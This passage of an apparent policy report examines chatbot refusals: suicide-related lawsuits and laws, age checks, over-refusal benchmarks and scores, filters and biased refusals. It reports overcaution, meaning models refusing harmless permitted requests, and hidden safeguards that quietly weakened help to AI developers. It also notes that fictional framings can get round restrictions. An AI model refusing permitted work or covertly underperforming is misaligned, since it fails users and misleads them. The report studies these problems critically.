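*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press that its version for teenagers reduces their exposure to material about self-harm, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This average is a poor measure of the risk, because the lawsuits concern the small number of people who talk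 to ChatGPT for hours.

### Companion-chatbot laws

Some states have told developers in advance what they must do. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions for customer service and some video games. ChatGPT may well fit that definition even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

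An operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has required companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025, and its attorney general enforces the rule. Other states have passed chatbot laws, but most of the early suits relied on older rules about products and negligence, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

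These statutes give a developer more certainty than a jury verdict that comes years later, and they require a response to distress but not a refusal. Their weakness is that referrals are easier to count than help. From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they made. Gemini's replies in *The Goldilocks Zone* would have done very well by this measure, though few offered any support.

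Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in October 2025. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. No developer could honestly rule out such harms, and Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

### Adults and age checks

Supporters of liability can point out that OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, whereas legislation usually takes months or years. But nobody has shown that the new measures prevented deaths. The high rate of direct answers through the API also suggests that developers have protected their own chatbots better than the products other companies build on their models.

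Critics fear that the same pressure makes chatbots useless to adults who need to discuss suicide frankly, such as a widower trying to understand his wife's suicide or a volunteer training for a crisis line. Altman conceded in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. Adults also complained that OpenAI switched them to another model in the middle of emotional conversations. Still, the five public chatbots answered 98% of low-risk questions in March 2026, so the lawsuits had not stopped them from discussing suicide in general. People who disclose their own suicidal thoughts face the greater danger, as Grok's replies showed.

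Developers hope to reduce this conflict by treating adults and teenagers differently. OpenAI said in September 2025 that ChatGPT could help an adult write a story involving suicide but should not do so for a teenager. This requires the company to know which users are adults. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its age estimator correctly classifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults. The teenagers' version would then have 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of its users would be adults, while 10,000 minors would remain in the adult version.

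An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can prove her age with a selfie or, in some cases, an identity document. Altman called this a compromise of adults' privacy but thought it worthwhile. In 2025, hackers obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. An adult who wants to talk about suicide has more reason than most users to avoid linking her face or name to the conversation, and may leave rather than prove her age.

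Age checks also miss many of the people at risk. Five of the early coordinated cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A perfect age check would have left three of the five in the adult version. A developer could instead withhold information about methods from everyone, offer everyone in distress a conversation that leads towards human help, and use age mainly to decide whether to alert a parent. Adults mistaken for minors would then lose little, and few adults would need to show identification to use ChatGPT.

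## Harmless requests refused by mistake

Families can sue a developer for restricting its chatbot too little, but users have almost no way to sue over a wrongful refusal. Most wrongful refusals do little harm. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, but a player could easily find the answer elsewhere. A wrongful refusal matters more to a biologist who needs the answer for her work, or to a comedian whose chatbot won't write about people like her.

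### Tests of wrongful refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures the problem with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing as few words of the safe ones as possible. One pair contrasts "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, with "kill a person". Another changes a question about where to buy a can of coke into a request for cocaine. The test needs both kinds of prompt because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

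In the original tests, which are now out of date, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. The models seemed to react to alarming words regardless of the rest of the sentence. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in dangerous requests during Llama 2's safety training. GPT-4 had a narrower problem with privacy and often refused questions about fictional people, such as a request for James Bond's social security number.

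The study also shows a trade-off within a single model between refusing safe prompts and failing to refuse unsafe ones. Without safety instructions, a small model from the French company Mistral fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts and only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. With the instructions, it refused 87.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 9.6% of the safe ones.

A model can do well on this test and still refuse harmless requests elsewhere, because the test's prompts are short, simple questions in English. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides a larger set of 580 prompts and adds multi-turn conversations. Developers can also train their models on any published test, which makes a good score less informative.

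### Recent scores

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on *XSTest* and three other sets of prompts, using AI models to classify the replies. The table gives results for five small models on one of those sets, OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look risky.

| Model | Wrongful refusals | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
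| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of answering harmful ones. Airavata, a Hindi model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a developer does not have to accept many wrongful refusals to prevent harmful replies. The rates of harmful replies are less certain than the refusal rates, because the AI judges often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

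This correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer tightens the rules on one of them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 does show this, with tests in seven languages of each model both alone and on Anthropic's consumer service, claude.ai, which adds hidden instructions. The leak rates here are the share of harmful prompts that did not get a harmless reply.

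| Model | Wrongful refusals, alone | Wrongful refusals, claude.ai | Leaks, alone | Leaks, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |

With the instructions, every model leaked less and refused more. For Fable 5.1, leaks fell by almost five percentage points and wrongful refusals rose by a third of a point. This trade is less favorable than it looks, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Anthropic also graded strictly, and many replies it counted as leaks discouraged drug use but included some practical detail.

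The trade-off has become much milder since 2023, at least on tests like these. However, Anthropic ran these tests without the separate filters it applies to its public models, and those filters can block far more requests than the model refuses.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter detects one of these subjects, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the company tuned the filters conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

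According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on about 8% of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic, however, described the model's rate of wrongful refusals as very low in its system card.

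These findings are compatible because the system card's claim covers subjects such as users' wellbeing and bias, and most people rarely ask about viruses or software flaws. An average over all sessions therefore hides how badly a filter affects the few people who work on a restricted subject. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistakes, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone build a weapon.

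Outsiders can send a model thousands of prompts and count the refusals, but they can't see what ordinary users ask for. Only the developer can count how many real requests its filters block, and it still has to examine a sample to learn how many of those blocks were mistakes. The 5% figure for Fable 5 includes requests that Anthropic was right to stop, so it is not the rate of mistaken refusals.

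Nobody outside the company can count a restriction that users don't notice. Fable 5's filters on biology and cybersecurity were visible to users, but other safeguards made the model less capable for people developing advanced AI without telling them. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. An engineer who got poor help with a training program might have blamed her own prompt, or concluded that the model was bad at the task.

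### Safe partial answers

OpenAI has tried to reduce wrongful refusals by changing how its models handle ambiguous requests. It trained earlier models to judge whether the user meant harm, then either answer in full or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a pyrotechnician or a bomb-maker. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the company instead trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can.

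During training, each practice reply gets one score for safety and another for helpfulness, and the program multiplies the two. Suppose a user asks how much current it takes to ignite a firework. To use invented scores, full wiring instructions might get 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a combined score of 0.1. A flat refusal might get 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, also for a combined score of 0.1. A reply that explains the general principle and refers the user to the manufacturer's data might get 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness. Its combined score of 0.6 is the highest, so the model learns to reply that way.

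OpenAI reported that the new method made replies safer, especially to questions whose answers could be put to innocent or dangerous use. It also reported that the remaining mistakes were less severe and that the model was substantially more helpful. GPT-5 differed from earlier models in other ways too, but a controlled experiment inside the company found similar results.

A pyrotechnician who gets a partial answer may still leave without the number she needed. Anyone counting refusals would probably record her conversation as a success, because the model replied. As developers replace refusals with partial answers, refusal rates will therefore fall faster than the number of users who don't get what they asked for.

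### How users react

Users seem to prefer partial answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information without the details needed to act on it reduced negative reactions by more than 50% compared with flat refusals. The user's motive made almost no difference, so people with innocent reasons were not noticeably more offended by a refusal than people with bad ones. However, the participants were judging examples, and someone who needs the answer for their own work might care more about the missing details.

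In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several ways for a chatbot to decline a request. Participants found a brief refusal without a reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than the other styles. They generally liked replies that steered them towards something the chatbot could do.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) found a similar pattern in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' replies. Refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary replies, and less often than replies in which the model said it was unable to do the task. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. People wrote their own prompts, which makes the evidence more realistic, but visitors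 to such a site may be less patient with refusals than other users.

None of these studies shows that politer refusals are more likely to be correct. A developer could make users happier with mistaken refusals without reducing how often they happen.

### Developers' published rules

Both OpenAI and Anthropic accept in their published rules that refusing requests has drawbacks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists users' freedom and preventing harm among its aims. Under the spec, models should assume good intentions, avoid lecturing and help with whatever part of a request they can.

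Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train Claude, treats excessive caution as a real risk, not a safe default. Its examples include citing unlikely harms, assuming bad intent on thin evidence and refusing to engage with fiction. Under the constitution, Claude should be open about declining and not pass off a deliberately worse answer as its best, though it need not always give its reasons. Fable 5's invisible safeguards were hard to reconcile with that principle, even if the constitution governs the model's conduct and not the company's filters.

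Under the constitution, Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. Suppose a thousand people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Nearly all of them want to avoid an accident, and the few who don't could easily find the information elsewhere, so Claude should answer. If the answer would help someone make a weapon capable of mass killing, Claude should refuse even if only one person in a million meant harm.

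A company can't know who is asking, so it is sensible for it to base its rules on how people in general might use an answer. But an honest user can then be refused an answer because of what strangers might do with it, whereas a court generally judges a person on her own conduct.

Published rules give users a standard to check a model's behaviour against, which human rights law also requires states to provide. But the rules leave a lot to the model's judgement, and a user who believes a reply broke them has nobody who can decide whether it did.

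### Who gets refused

Wrongful refusals affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier version refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A rule against hateful speech had blocked a reply to someone it was probably meant to protect. Several models also gave weaker protection against attacks on disabled people, so the extra refusals did not come from equal caution about every group.

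Refusals can also depend on what users reveal about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara added short user biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without one. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for forbidden information when told that the user was young, female or Asian American. Its refusals also varied with the user's favourite American football team.

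Both studies used invented users and models that developers have since replaced. They show that a model can treat the same question differently depending on who asks it, but not how often this happens today. Anthropic's overall scores can't show that either, because they combine seven languages. An overall rate of 0.34% could mean 0.34% in each language, or almost none in English and over 2% in Hindi.

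The evidence on dialect comes mainly from social media. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that automated hate speech detectors wrongly flagged posts in African American English. A filter trained on similar examples could make the same mistake with chatbot users' requests.

### Comedians

Mirowski and colleagues studied comedians, who often need to write things that a filter might flag as offensive. They recruited 20 professionals who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. In three-hour workshops, the comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience in groups.

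The comedians' main complaint about the filters was that they removed material too early. A comedian often writes something crude or cruel, then cuts it or finds the joke in it. One participant said that AI models start removing such material "before you have a chance to explore". Another pointed out that writers moderate themselves anyway, since they don't have to use a bad line. A third, who wrote dark comedy, said the chatbot wrongly treated the material as a sign of suicidal feelings and stopped helping.

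The filters also treated identities unevenly. A chatbot answered one woman's request for a comic monologue about Asian women with a statement about respect and inclusion. Another participant reported that the chatbot expressed discomfort with such a monologue but wrote one from the perspective of a white man. A comedian of colour can make jokes about racism that would be ugly coming from someone else, but the model has no information about who will perform them.

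Fewer restrictions would not have made the chatbots funny. One participant compared their jokes to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist", and many thought good comedy needed personal experience. The comedians gave the tools an average of 54.6 out of 100 for supporting creativity. With only 20 participants and models from 2023, the study can't show how common these refusals are now. It is better evidence of what writers lose when a chatbot refuses, which is often a bad draft they would have improved.

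### Fiction writers

Novelists have a related problem when they ask a model to write villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), by Yi and colleagues, asked models to play characters ranging from heroes to thoroughly evil people, and found that they performed worse as the characters became less moral. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, often replacing a subtle schemer with someone who was merely angry. Because the models did not refuse, a writer might attribute the poor result to a lack of skill. The study tested only models, so it doesn't show how many novelists have given up on a character for this reason.

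Developers have good reason to be careful with fiction, because people also use it to get round restrictions. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon but will have a fictional chemist explain it, the restriction achieves nothing. Röttger and colleagues thought it might be worth refusing a question about staging a massacre for a television show to prevent such workarounds. Anthropic's tests found that Claude Opus 5 was still somewhat susceptible to fictional and role-play framings.

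Developers sometimes restrict more fiction than the risk of harm justifies. Working instructions for a bomb are just as dangerous in a novel, but a murderer's motives or a convincing lie to his wife give readers no new ability to hurt anyone. A model trained to give safe partial answers should be able to write a bomb-making scene and leave the chemistry vague, as most thriller writers do.

### The AI Dungeon filter

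In 2021, a filter on the game AI Dungeon blocked innocent stories and had other effects as well. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (Hua and Raley, 2023) describes AI Dungeon as a text adventure game built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Players type what their character does, and the model continues the story. By 2021, the game's maker, Latitude, was also using OpenAI's more powerful GPT-3.

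Some players were using Latitude's game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and in April 2021 Latitude introduced a filter. According to WIRED, players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off. The filter had apparently connected the age with something else in the scene, much as Llama 2 reacted to the word "kill".

Latitude also said that its staff might read private stories that the filter flagged. A mistaken flag could therefore block a harmless sentence about a laptop and also expose a story the player had never meant to show anyone. In private fiction, people write about fears and sexual fantasies that they would not discuss with a friend. Few players objected to the filter's purpose, but many objected to its errors and to staff reading their stories.

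Human review is useful because a person can see at once that the laptop is harmless. Without it, a player would have to accept the filter's decision. A fairer system would let the player choose whether to send a blocked passage for review, unless the company had strong evidence of a real crime.

Later in 2021, Latitude said it would stop moderating unpublished single-player stories and instead prevent the model from generating certain material. By then, former players had launched a rival called NovelAI, which promised more privacy and fewer restrictions.

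### Adult fiction

Writers are usually told that they can use another tool, and NovelAI's success supports that reply. A company also need not allow every use of its product, just as a newspaper need not print every letter. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* similarly describes Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating for users but within the company's rights.

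The reply is persuasive about rules that a company has chosen and announced. It does not justify mistakes, because Latitude never decided to forbid mentions of old laptops. Switching is also harder when a writer's word processor comes with one company's model, or when she discovers the restriction halfway through a book.

OpenAI's Model Spec has permitted erotica in creative and other suitable contexts since February 2025. That October, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, as part of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI then postponed the plan repeatedly. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reports that by September 6, 2026, the company had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

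The delay is understandable because OpenAI needs to keep minors out and can misjudge users' ages. But a romance novelist who read the published rule would expect help that the product may not give her. Firmly ruling out that help in the written rules would be less generous but more useful, because she could choose another tool before starting.

### Appeals by refused users

Users usually have no one to appeal to when an AI system refuses their request. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) describes trying OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 for the first time in July 2022. Grimm asked for a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon, who was known for painting both popes and crucifixions, and received a warning that the request might violate the content policy and that further violations might lead to automatic suspension.

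The warning did not identify the rule behind the block. The policy it linked to had eleven broad categories, including politics and health, and required images to be suitable for all ages. The block may have been correct under OpenAI's rules, but Grimm had no way to find out and could have lost the account by testing similar prompts. This is one person's experience of a product that OpenAI has since replaced. It still shows why the threat of losing an account makes a wrongful refusal worse, since a cautious user will also stop making requests that the filter would have allowed.

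A right of appeal would not be enough by itself. When Twitter removed one of Grimm's posts in 2021, it identified the rule it was applying. But its appeal form seemed to allow no more text than a tweet, and three days later Twitter rejected the appeal in a form email with no details filled in. Grimm had looked forward in the post to oil executives facing capital punishment, so Twitter may well have been right to remove it, but Grimm never learned whether anyone had considered the argument in the appeal.

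A user whose harmless request is refused can reword it, report the answer or try another model. OpenAI and Anthropic also take appeals against account suspensions, but this doesn't help someone who still has an account and only wants an answer. Some professionals have a better option. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions. A hospital laboratory can prove what it does much more easily than a novelist can.

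Users have little legal recourse when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, since the developer's terms of service usually let it decline requests. A subscriber might have a consumer protection claim if a company advertised its chatbot for writing thrillers and then blocked them, but few people would sue over a monthly fee. Discrimination law applies more readily to a model that refuses users because of their race than to one that refuses prompts about a race, since the second model refuses those prompts from everyone.

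The EU's Digital Services Act lets people contest the removal of a post and requires platforms to give reasons. Grimm calculates from the EU's public database that platforms reported about 500 million moderation decisions a month in the second half of 2025. It is unclear whether the same duties cover a chatbot that declines to write something, because the user has not posted anything for the company to remove. Legislators could extend the duties to chatbots, but most refusals matter too little to justify the expense of a full hearing. A cheaper rule would require the developer to tell the user that it had restricted the answer and under which policy, and to review a sample of complaints.

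Wrongly refused users, like many of the people whom restrictions protect, each lose too little to sue. They have done best when someone with an audience complained on their behalf. Meta removed Llama 2's safety instructions after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticised them. Removing the instructions cut the model's full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%. Anthropic apologised for its invisible safeguards after a well-known research firm objected. An amateur novelist who can't get a model to keep a villain cruel is much less likely to get either company's attention.
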